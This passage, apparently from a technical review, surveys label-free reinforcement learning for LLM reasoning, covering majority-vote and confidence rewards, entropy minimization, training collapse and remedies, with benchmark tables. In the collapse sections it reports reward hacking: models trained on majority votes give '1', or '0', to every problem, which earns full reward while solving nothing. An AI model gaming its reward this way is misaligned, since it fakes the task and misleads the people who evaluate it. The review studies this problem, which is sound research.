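| RLOO, gold labels | 73.0 | 23.3 | 31.2 | 43.9 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| Answer share | 73.2 | 15.6 | 26.1 | 40.7 | – | – |
| EM-FT | 67.2 | 14.4 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| EM-RL, sequence | 67.2 | 21.1 | 30.9 | 41.6 | 31.1 | 21.7 |
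| EM-RL, token | 70.8 | 18.9 | 30.9 | 42.9 | 29.5 | 24.5 |

The token reward came within about a point of RLOO on the math average. It also did well on programming, where there are no matching final answers for the answer-share reward to count. Ordinary fine-tuning on labeled solutions did much worse, averaging 25.7% on math. The differences between the better methods are too small to rank them. The AIME set has 90 problems and the AMC set has 83, so one problem changes the score on either by more than a point.

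The comparison isn't completely label-free, because Agarwal and colleagues used accuracy on a validation set to decide when to stop training each method. They stopped EM-FT after about 40 steps and the reinforcement-learning methods after about 100. Choosing the stopping point this way probably helps confidence training in particular, since long runs can undo its gains.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained much less. RLOO raised its average on the same five math benchmarks from 19.6% to 25.6%, but the three label-free versions reached only 19.9% to 20.5%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also gained almost nothing, going from 65.9% to at most 66.3% accuracy, when predicting which statement a person would agree with from their other survey answers. Agarwal and colleagues attribute both results to confidence being a poor predictor of correctness in these cases.

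### Self-certainty and INTUITOR

Zhao, Kang and colleagues kept GRPO but replaced the correctness check with self-certainty, a score for how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. They call the method INTUITOR. For a response of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V,

self-certainty = −(1 / TV) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V × p(v | earlier tokens)).

Self-certainty resembles entropy, but it weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while entropy weights each token by its probability. The two measures can therefore rank predictions differently. In a four-token vocabulary, if one token has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 and the self-certainty is 2.08. If two tokens share almost all the probability equally and the other two have 0.0001 each, the entropy is 0.70 and the self-certainty is 3.57. The model is more confident in the first case if confidence is measured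 by entropy, but more confident in the second if it is measured by self-certainty. The second case scores higher on self-certainty, despite the split between two tokens, because self-certainty depends heavily on how low the probabilities of unlikely tokens are.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with seven responses per problem for the smaller models. The table compares INTUITOR with GRPO using gold labels. CRUXEval tests whether a model can predict a short program's output.

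| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.7 |
| 1.5B | Gold labels | 74.7 | 56.0 | 5.6 | 32.8 | 31.5 |
| 1.5B | INTUITOR | 71.1 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| 3B | None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 | 37.7 |
| 3B | Gold labels | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| 3B | INTUITOR | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 | 37.9 |
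| 7B | None | 55.3 | 63.6 | 2.6 | 17.8 | 49.7 |
| 7B | Gold labels | 82.9 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| 7B | INTUITOR | 87.3 | 75.0 | 19.0 | 57.4 | 51.4 |

Training with INTUITOR gave slightly worse results in mathematics than training with gold labels for the two smaller models, and results at least as good for the 7B model. The 3B model trained with a majority-vote reward scored 63.6% on MATH-500, as well as it did with gold labels.

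The 3B model's improvement on LiveCodeBench is striking because the model trained only on mathematics, and training with gold labels gave no improvement. But the improvement depended on the penalty for drifting from the original model. Without that penalty, the model scored 8.1%, below the untrained model's 9.3%. With the 7B model, training with gold labels did about as well as INTUITOR on LiveCodeBench.

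After training, the model's self-certainty was still higher for its correct responses on MATH-500 than for its wrong ones, and the separation was clearer than in the model trained on gold labels.

### RENT and the entropy of the final answer

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used average token entropy as the reward in a method called RENT:

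reward = −(1/T) Σ Hₜ.

RENT uses the reward from the token version of EM-RL, divided by the length of the response. Dividing by length removes the advantage of short responses but gives one to long, predictable text. Like TTRL, RENT doesn't use the benchmark answers, and it trains on the benchmark questions themselves for every benchmark except GSM8K. It improved accuracy on several common reasoning benchmarks.

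Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the improvement to reinforcing reasoning that makes the model confident in its answers. But high confidence in the answer tokens can be misleading, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it down. In the addition example, a model that has computed 7 + 5 = 12 but forgotten to carry the 1 may be nearly certain of 32. The answer tokens then have low entropy in every response, even though the responses give different answers. Measuring uncertainty about the answer requires comparing several responses, as majority voting does.

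### Ten steps on one prompt

Confidence training needs little data. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single prompt, a word problem about wind pressure on a sail, for ten steps with a batch size of 64. The loss was average token entropy, so the method is close to EM-FT. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over eight responses per question. "One labeled prompt" means reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps on one problem with its answer. KK is a set of logic puzzles.

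| Training | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AMC | KK | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 11.0 | 17.2 | 44.1 | 1.0 | 48.9 |
| One labeled prompt | 78.6 | 36.0 | 43.7 | 61.9 | 5.8 | 60.3 |
| One unlabeled prompt | 78.8 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 70.3 | 17.4 | 65.1 |

Users should expect worse results than these, for two reasons. Gao and colleagues chose the prompt because the model's responses to it varied most between right and wrong, which they could measure only with a known answer. (The dataset gives 12.8 miles per hour, although the exact solution is about 12.7.) The results also depended heavily on the random seed, and the average score could differ by a factor of two between seeds with identical settings. The researchers preferred a training temperature of 0.5 for their final results because the larger spread of scores produced higher peaks, so the table seems to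 describe an unusually good run. Training on many prompts reached only 68.0% on MATH-500, close to the 67.2% that Agarwal and colleagues found with EM-FT.

Qwen2.5 may also have seen some of the public test questions during pretraining. The 2026 version of the work, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, addresses this concern with a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers pretrained from scratch on strictly decontaminated data. One-shot training still produced substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding. The effect therefore does not require leaked answers, though they could still inflate other models' scores.

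Gao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the logits. They collected the logits of all tokens at all positions from responses to 20 prompts and computed their skewness,

skewness = average of ((z − μ) / σ)³,

where z is a logit and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the whole collection. A positive value means that the distribution has a long tail on the right, among the high scores. Entropy minimization increased the skewness, to 1.54, while reinforcement learning with gold labels reduced it. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning after entropy minimization, it fell from 1.54 to 1.47. They call this change a logit shift. In the 2026 version, they describe it as amplifying tokens that already had high probability and suppressing the unlikely ones.

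The earlier paper also argues that the shift helps by giving the model more high-probability tokens to choose from. This is hard to reconcile with the loss, which falls when probability concentrates on fewer tokens. Skewness also doesn't depend on whether the favored tokens are correct, so the logit shift describes how the model changed but doesn't explain why accuracy rose.

Gao and colleagues call the method "distribution shaping" rather than learning, mainly because the loss and the scores improved together only until about step 10. After that, the loss kept falling while accuracy in mathematics declined. The size of the training set supports their reading, since one problem about wind can hardly teach a model to program or solve logic puzzles. Training changes parameters that affect many tasks, but the knowledge must come almost entirely from pretraining. Tent's early gains on noisy images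 also came from a few updates to shared parameters and faded when training continued.

### Better format

At least part of the improvement comes from models learning to respond properly to the prompt. Before training, the 1.5B model in the INTUITOR experiments often produced repetitive nonsense when asked a question as a chat message. It scored 0.2% on GSM8K in that format, but 29.7% on MMLU-Pro, where Zhao and colleagues used the benchmark's own format. Training added 71 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro also tests knowledge of many subjects, so format may not explain the whole difference.

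The 7B model shows a similar pattern. Before training, it did worse than the 3B model on GSM8K, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval. Weaker reasoning is unlikely to be the reason, although the two models received different prompts. An untrained model's score also varies with who tests it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.8% on MATH-500 when tested by Agarwal and colleagues, 46.7% in *TTRL* and 53.0% when tested by Gao and colleagues. Some of the gain measured in one evaluation would therefore be part of the starting score in another.

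The speed of the improvement also suggests that it comes from format. After ten steps of INTUITOR, the 3B model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH-500, slightly above its scores at the end of training. A model that already follows instructions has less to gain in this way. One-shot entropy minimization raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on four math benchmarks only from 50.9% to 51.5%.

### Less random sampling

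A more confident model also makes fewer random choices. If that were the main benefit, a user could get it without training by lowering the temperature. EM-INF roughly tests this, because it sharpens the probabilities without changing the model. The table shows Agarwal and colleagues' results for three instruction-tuned models. The number before each slash is the average accuracy on five math benchmarks, and the number after it is the accuracy on university physics problems. "Adaptive temperature" lowers the temperature at each token until the entropy reaches a target.

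| Decoding | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.1 | 44.2 / 18.6 | 40.5 / 23.4 | 19.6 / 17.5 |
| Greedy | 45.1 / 18.8 | 40.8 / 23.7 | 19.6 / 16.1 |
| Adaptive temperature | 45.3 / 23.7 | 43.3 / 25.8 | 23.1 / 19.9 |
| EM-INF | 46.4 / 23.1 | 42.0 / 26.9 | 21.7 / 20.4 |

EM-INF gained about 1 to 2 points over greedy decoding in mathematics and 3 to 4 in physics. Greater certainty can't explain these gains, because greedy decoding is even more certain than EM-INF. Either some randomness at uncertain tokens is useful, perhaps because it breaks up repetition, or part of the difference is chance. EM-INF's best-known result is on SciCode, a set of research programming tasks, where it raised the share of main problems that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved from 4.6% to 10.7%, above the 9.2% of OpenAI's GPT-4o. There are only 65 main problems, so this is an increase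 from three solved to seven, compared with six for GPT-4o. On the easier subproblems, GPT-4o was well ahead, at 35.4% against 27.1%.

The INTUITOR results show that less random sampling can't fully explain the gains from training. Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, both before and after training, and the 3B model still gained 12 points on GSM8K. Training must therefore have changed which tokens were most likely.

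One-shot entropy minimization is harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that their trained models became less accurate as the evaluation temperature rose, while models trained with gold labels often became more accurate. They suggest that entropy minimization strengthens good tokens that were already likely, which makes greedy decoding work well, while gold labels also strengthen good tokens that were less likely. The one-shot gains should therefore be measured against the untrained model with greedy decoding rather than ordinary sampling. Lower entropy may not be essential, since CityU Miao Lab's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* found that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B toward higher entropy raised its MATH-500 score from 39.8% to 63.8% at temperature zero.

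### Better reasoning

The best evidence for better reasoning comes from after the early gains. In the INTUITOR runs, accuracy on LiveCodeBench kept rising after accuracy on MATH-500 had leveled off. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on programming problems and read its responses to ten LiveCodeBench questions at several points in training. The model first learned to produce valid code and later began to explain its reasoning before writing the code. It was not rewarded for explanations, so it seems to have learned to reason first because doing so made it more confident in what followed. However, ten questions are a small sample, and writing out the steps may only bring out an ability the model already had. The main results in these studies are for single responses, which can't distinguish a new ability from an existing one that the model now uses more reliably.

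Confidence training helped when it came before training with gold labels but did harm when it came after. With the 3B model, one pass of INTUITOR through the MATH problems followed by one pass with gold labels reached 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with gold labels. Gao and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily when they minimized entropy after reinforcement learning with gold labels, and SimpleRL-Zoo, a model that had already had such training, dropped from 50.6% to 44.7% on the four math benchmarks. These results fit better with the idea that confidence training helps a base model quickly pick up habits that training with gold labels would also teach than with the idea that it mainly teaches new reasoning, which should have helped SimpleRL-Zoo too.

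## What happens when label-free training continues

Many of the gains from majority-vote and confidence rewards come from short runs or from runs that researchers stopped near their best point. Two 2025 studies with longer runs found that accuracy can rise and then fall, as it does when Tent adapts image classifiers.

### Collapse with a majority-vote reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same reward as TTRL, but mostly on problems separate from the test questions. Each step used 16 problems, with 32 responses per problem. The three training sets were 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, a collection of 17,398 mostly competition-style problems.

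Label-free training on MATH and the older AIME problems reached about the same best accuracy on new competition problems as training with gold labels. With DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as with gold labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy reached with gold labels, and then fell sharply. The model had seen fewer than 10,000 of the problems by then, so the decline began before any were repeated. With MATH, accuracy also collapsed, but only after more than two passes through the data.

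As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward jumped and the model moved far from its original behavior. After 1,200 steps it answered "1" to every problem. When asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then the answer 1. Giving the same answer every time earns the full reward, because the majority answer then matches all 32 responses. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. The tokens around the answer were almost random, so token entropy was high even though the answer never varied.

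Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can maximize this reward by giving the same answer to every problem. They expect a model to find this solution sooner on hard problems, where consistent answers are easier to produce than correct ones. Results for the larger Qwen3-14B-Base fit this explanation, since it also collapsed on DAPO and remained stable on MATH.

### Decline with confidence rewards

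In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three confidence rewards: self-certainty, low average token entropy, and the average log-probability of the tokens in a response. They trained on 7,500 MATH problems, 128 per step, so one pass took about 59 steps. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500 for some of their runs.

| Model | Reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
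|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Token entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | collapsed | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Token entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Token entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |

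Zhang and colleagues put the turning point at about 20 steps, but it varied widely between models. At step 80, some models were still far above their starting accuracy, and the math-specialized model was still improving.

Qwen2.5-3B's early gain came from using the required format more often. With self-certainty as the reward, the number of correct answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288 by step 20, while the number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289. By step 40, the number in any format had fallen to 261, so the model had become worse at solving the problems.

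Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that confidence training suppresses words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to appear where the model is uncertain and about to reconsider. This helps at first, because before training Qwen3-1.7B sometimes found the right answer and then kept checking it until it ran out of tokens. Later, the model stops catching its mistakes. On one problem at step 80, it computed 5 + 7 − 12 − 8 − 5, got −5 instead of −13, and gave its answer without checking.

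The evidence for this explanation is mixed. These words became rarer in all four models that Zhang and colleagues examined. But in Qwen3-4B they were as common at step 80 as at step 20, while accuracy with self-certainty fell from 57.1% to 52.2%. Something else must have contributed to that decline.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a model needs high initial entropy to benefit from training. To test this, they averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with an initial entropy of 0.49 or more improved with training, and those at 0.44 or below barely did. However, a mixture with more of the instruction-tuned model probably also follows the required format better, so it would have less to gain.

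### How the majority answer gains probability

He and colleagues give a mathematical account of training on majority votes. Suppose training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the drift from the current model. The best solution multiplies the probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A majority-vote reward is 1 or 0, so responses with the majority answer are multiplied by exp(1/β) and all others by 1. If the majority answer has probability p, its new probability is

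p′ = p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

This is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of the majority answer divided by the probability of everything else:

p′ / (1 − p′) = exp(1/β) × p / (1 − p).

With β = 1, each full step multiplies the majority answer's odds by about 2.72. A majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, whether it is right or wrong. If it is wrong and the correct answer starts at 30%, the correct answer falls to 18%, then 8%, then 3.5%. The chance that ten samples include the correct answer drops from 97% to about 30%.

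A full step means training until the model reaches this solution, then using the result as the starting point for the next step. An actual update covers only a fraction η of the distance:

new p = p + η(p′ − p).

He and colleagues prove that p converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and η never falls below some positive minimum. Near the end, each step multiplies the remaining probability, 1 − p, by about 1 − η(1 − exp(−1/β)). With η = 1 and β = 1, this factor is about 0.37. The final model gives only responses that reach its initial majority answer, in the same relative proportions as before training. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly shows that a majority-based reward drives the probability of the model's top answer to 1 and leads to reward hacking if that answer is wrong.

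The formula does not predict how fast real training proceeds. Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.005, for which a single full step would multiply the odds by exp(200), and He and colleagues used no drift penalty in their default runs. The size and number of updates therefore matter much more than β. The derivation also measures drift from the current model, whereas many training runs penalize drift from a fixed copy of the original. With a fixed copy and β = 1, the 40% majority would rise to 64% and stay there.

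### Why the theorem does not predict collapse

If no majority answer ever changes, accuracy on the training problems converges to the accuracy of the model's initial majority vote. This is usually higher than the model's initial pass@1, so the theorem by itself implies that accuracy rises and does not later fall. The collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment must involve something the theorem's assumptions exclude.

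He and colleagues tested the assumption that the majority answer stays fixed by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 responses per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share of responses rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% over 50 steps. Their ordinary runs used only eight responses, which makes the vote much noisier. If two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the less likely one wins a vote of eight about 39% of the time when ties are broken at random. A few such wins early in training could make it the more likely answer.

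The theorem also treats each prompt separately, as if training on one problem had no effect on the others. Runs on single problems can't test this assumption, but TTRL's results contradict it. TTRL raised single-answer accuracy above that of the initial majority vote, even when He and colleagues took that vote over 1,024 samples, so some wrong majorities must have become right. Training had the opposite effect in Shafayat and colleagues' run, where the majority answer became 1 even on problems where the model had originally favored another answer.

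Training on one problem can correct wrong majority answers to other problems early on and overturn right ones later. The theorem explains why a model becomes more certain of an answer, but not why it would start giving the same answer to different questions.

### Longer runs and different settings

He et al. ran most of their experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training on the DAPO dataset with 64 problems per step and eight responses per problem. One pass through the dataset took about 270 steps. Early in training, majority-vote rewards matched or beat gold labels on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on these benchmarks fell, and fewer of the rewards agreed with the true answers.

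He and colleagues then looked for settings that would prevent the decline. The model collapsed sooner with more responses per vote, within 220 steps with 16 responses and within 180 with 32. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for the whole pass. If noisy votes were the main cause of collapse, larger votes should have delayed it. The researchers suggest that larger votes instead strengthen the push toward the majority answer.

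Updating the model after each problem in a batch, instead of once for the whole batch, led to collapse within 20 steps. But those 20 steps contain about 1,280 updates, so the effect of this setting may mostly have been more training per step. A drift penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

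He and colleagues conclude that a model's prior knowledge determines when it collapses, and they propose comparing models by the number of training steps before collapse. They also call eventual collapse inevitable, which goes further than their evidence. The 1,000-step run used one small model on mathematics, and training with self-certainty and a drift penalty did not collapse in their tests, although it also produced little improvement. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

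### Three patterns of failure

How a model fails depends on what its reward leaves unconstrained. He et al. compared five rewards on the same model and data, after tuning the settings for each.

Accuracy declined gradually when the reward was majority voting or self-certainty, but neither reward caused a collapse within one pass. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, the answers kept getting shorter.

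The two rewards that average over tokens, one based on entropy and one on log-probability, led to repetition. Zhao, Kang and colleagues had found the same two biases, toward brevity when they rewarded total log-probability and toward padding when they rewarded average log-probability.

Shafayat and colleagues found another form of collapse, in which responses contained random words. A majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not encourage the model to keep the rest of the response readable. Monitoring for sudden changes in response length or readability could therefore detect some kinds of collapse without labels, but it would miss a model that writes fluent solutions while gradually becoming more confident in wrong answers.

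### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 MATH-500 problems to see what happens to individual answers. They repeated each problem 100 times, used average log-probability as the reward, and tracked whether greedy decoding gave the right answer.

Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct in only three of the 25 cases, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred. For the two problems that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually correct. For the one that got worse, it alternated between right and wrong.

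Training on a single problem mostly has the effect that the sharpening theory predicts. Larger changes appear when training on one problem affects the model's answers to another. In a follow-up, He and colleagues trained a model on problems where the highest-reward response was usually wrong, and the model learned to solve two problems it had not trained on.

### Why small training sets are more stable

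Because of these effects between problems, the number of different problems in the training set could matter. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO containing 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed, while all of the 512-problem runs did.

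The model repeated the smallest set 600 times but saw most of the largest set only once. Repetition therefore does not cause collapse, and for a fixed number of steps, training on fewer problems is safer.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest a simple reason. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, their model soon settled on one answer to each problem. Once all responses to a problem agree, their advantages are zero and the problem no longer affects training. A large dataset keeps supplying new problems on which the model's responses still differ, and training on each one pushes the model toward agreement. Eventually the model may learn a shortcut that makes its responses agree on every problem.

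He et al. propose instead that training on a small set of problems causes local overfitting and leaves the model's general behavior mostly unchanged. They measured drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability. After 600 steps, the divergence was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This result fits their proposal, but it would also follow from Shafayat et al.'s explanation, since a model that stops receiving useful rewards also stops drifting.

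Both explanations suggest that adapting to a small test set is safer than training on a large collection. In a direct test by He and colleagues, training on 40 AMC problems raised accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024 without collapse, while training on DAPO produced the usual rise and fall in accuracy. However, adapting to a small test set may bring smaller gains. Shafayat and colleagues found that test-time training improved the accuracy of a 32-sample majority vote only modestly, and that it helped more on larger test sets.

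All of these experiments used mathematics problems. The limit of somewhere between 128 and 512 problems comes from one model at one learning rate. A stream of new user questions would resemble the large dataset more than the small one, even if each batch were small.

### Loss of diversity

A model can avoid collapse and still lose the ability to find less common correct answers. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* by comparing pass@1 with pass@16. The table shows both, in percent, for models trained without labels on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. AIME 2025 was not part of the training. EVOL-RL is the remedy Zhou and colleagues propose.

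| Model | Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | None | 10.0 | 32.4 | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | TTRL | 16.7 | 16.7 | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | EVOL-RL | 20.6 | 40.9 | 17.1 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 12.0 | 39.4 | 8.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | TTRL | 20.0 | 20.0 | 11.4 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | EVOL-RL | 25.4 | 38.1 | 16.5 | 34.7 |

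After TTRL, the 4B model's pass@1 and pass@16 on AIME 2024 were equal, so it solved five of the 30 problems on every attempt and never solved the other 25. The convergence theorem describes this kind of endpoint. TTRL made the model's single answers more accurate but roughly halved the number of problems it could solve within 16 attempts, from about ten to five. Training on this small test set also made the smaller model slightly less accurate on AIME 2025.

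Other label-free rewards have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues trained the 4B model on MATH-500 with TTRL, EMPO and two other methods, and all four lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024. But the 8B model's pass@16 rose slightly after TTRL on MATH-500, from 39.4% to 40.1%.

Losing these rarer answers also makes wrong majorities harder to correct. Zhou and colleagues looked at MATH-500 problems where the 4B model's majority answer was wrong. Under TTRL, the share of these problems with at least one correct response fell from 45.1% at step 40 to 38.3% at step 105.

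### Remedies that prevent or delay decline

EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote but gives higher rewards to unusual reasoning. Responses with the majority answer receive between 0.5 and 1, and those with other answers receive between −1 and −0.5. Within each group, a response scores higher the more its reasoning differs from the others, as measured by comparing text embeddings. It also adds a bonus for token entropy and lets each training step raise the probability of rare, highly rewarded responses further than usual.

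Entropy and response length first fall under EVOL-RL, as they do under TTRL, but they later recover, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rises with them. Among problems where the majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one correct response had risen to 55.5% by step 105. The method therefore reverses the loss of diversity rather than only slowing it. But a wrong majority answer still gets a higher reward than a correct minority answer, so EVOL-RL keeps the correct answer available without directly favoring it.

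The novelty reward only partly explains why EVOL-RL works. When Zhou and colleagues removed it from training on AIME 2024, the 4B model's pass@16 on AIME 2025 fell only from 42.0% to 37.4%. Removing the entropy bonus instead lowered it to 27.8%. Removing the novelty reward had a larger effect when the training set was MATH-500, lowering pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. The same additions also improved training with gold labels, so part of EVOL-RL's advantage over TTRL probably comes from better reinforcement learning in general. The recovery at step 105 also doesn't establish that EVOL-RL prevents a later decline, since He and colleagues' most stable run didn't collapse until 1,000 steps.

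Shafayat and colleagues tried three other remedies, the simplest of which is to stop training early. A labeled sample of 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find a stopping point close to the best one for every test set. Stopping early avoids the damage but also ends the improvement, and it requires some gold labels.

Another remedy is to train only on the easiest third of DAPO, which can be selected without labels by choosing the problems where the original model's majority was largest. Training did not collapse over three passes through these problems, or roughly 1,090 steps, and accuracy was comparable to training on all of DAPO with gold labels. The reward quickly reached about 0.9, so the model could gain little more by making its answers agree more often. Shafayat and colleagues note that collapse could still happen with more training.

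The last is to take the majority votes once, from the original model, and never update them. This kept training stable, and accuracy was similar to that with updated votes. Fixed votes remove the shortcut of answering 1 to everything, because that answer now earns a reward only on problems where the original majority was 1. The drawback, as with the fixed teachers for image classifiers, is that the labels cannot improve along with the model.

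Fixed labels don't always prevent collapse. He and colleagues computed majority-vote labels once for 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates from the same saved responses. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC fell to zero. The important difference may be that Shafayat and colleagues' model kept writing new responses, while He and colleagues' model learned only from saved ones that became more outdated with every update.

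## The same rewards on different model families and subjects

If the structural reading is right, label-free training should help mainly where pretraining has already given a model the ability it needs. Three 2026 studies allow a rough test of this because each used the same rewards on several models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence rewards on programming. The third study, by He and colleagues, compared 11 Qwen and Llama models trained on mathematics with a majority-vote reward.

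The table shows their main results. The distilled Qwen model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which the company DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning samples. The Tulu model is Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning on example responses.

| Model | Subject | Reward | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | Majority vote | Stable gain | Rahman and colleagues |
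| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | Self-certainty | Collapse after about 200 steps | Rahman and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | Majority vote | Gain | Rahman and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | Majority vote | Reward jumps, accuracy falls | Rahman and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | Self-certainty | Collapse | Rahman and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | Either | Accuracy falls | Rahman and colleagues |
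| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | Majority vote | Collapse by step 200 | He and colleagues |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Mathematics | Majority vote | Stable | He and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | Majority vote | Collapse by step 40 | He and colleagues |
| Tulu, 8B | Mathematics | Majority vote | Gain, then later collapse | He and colleagues |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Code | Self-certainty | Early gain, then collapse | Jin and colleagues |
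| Qwen3-4B | Code | Self-certainty | Lasting gain | Jin and colleagues |

Majority voting held up best in models with extra training in mathematics or reasoning, as the structural reading predicts. But most rows differ from each other in several ways at once. For example, Rahman and colleagues' Llama models were instruction-tuned, while their Qwen models were base models.

### Extra mathematics in pretraining

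Rahman and colleagues chose training problems separately for each model. They sampled 16 responses to each problem, kept the problems the model solved between 1 and 15 times, and drew as evenly as possible from each level of difficulty. This step needs gold labels, but it makes the comparison fairer because each model could sometimes solve every problem it trained on.

The label-free runs used 1,024 problems. For majority voting, the model wrote 16 responses per problem to choose the label, and the update used eight of them. For self-certainty, the model wrote eight responses per problem.

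Comparing Qwen2.5-1.5B with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B nearly isolates the effect of pretraining, because they have the same architecture but the math model was trained on an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text. With majority voting on science problems, the math model improved and the general model got worse. Many of these physics, chemistry and biology problems need calculation, so it makes sense that mathematical training would help.

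The larger Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846 it was giving 0 as its final answer to every problem. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then answered 0. In this case, the collapse had damaged its final answer more than its reasoning.

### What lets a model learn from weak rewards

Rahman and colleagues also trained models on eight problems with gold labels and measured how many steps the training reward took to reach 99% of its maximum. On mathematics, this took 302 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 170 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 55 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The order was the same on science. Llama reached a high reward soonest but improved less on MATH-500, which suggests it was memorizing the eight answers.

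Models that learned slowly were also less affected by wrong labels. The researchers replaced some of the gold labels with the model's own most common wrong answer, as a wrong majority would. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models did worse on those subjects once half the labels were wrong, as did a Qwen model on graph puzzles. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast however many labels were wrong, so the model learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

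Rahman and colleagues attribute Llama's failure to low faithfulness, meaning that the reasoning in a response often doesn't support its final answer. They had OpenAI's o3 judge this on mathematics, and Llama's correct answers came with supporting reasoning much less often than Qwen's did. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety could not explain the failure.

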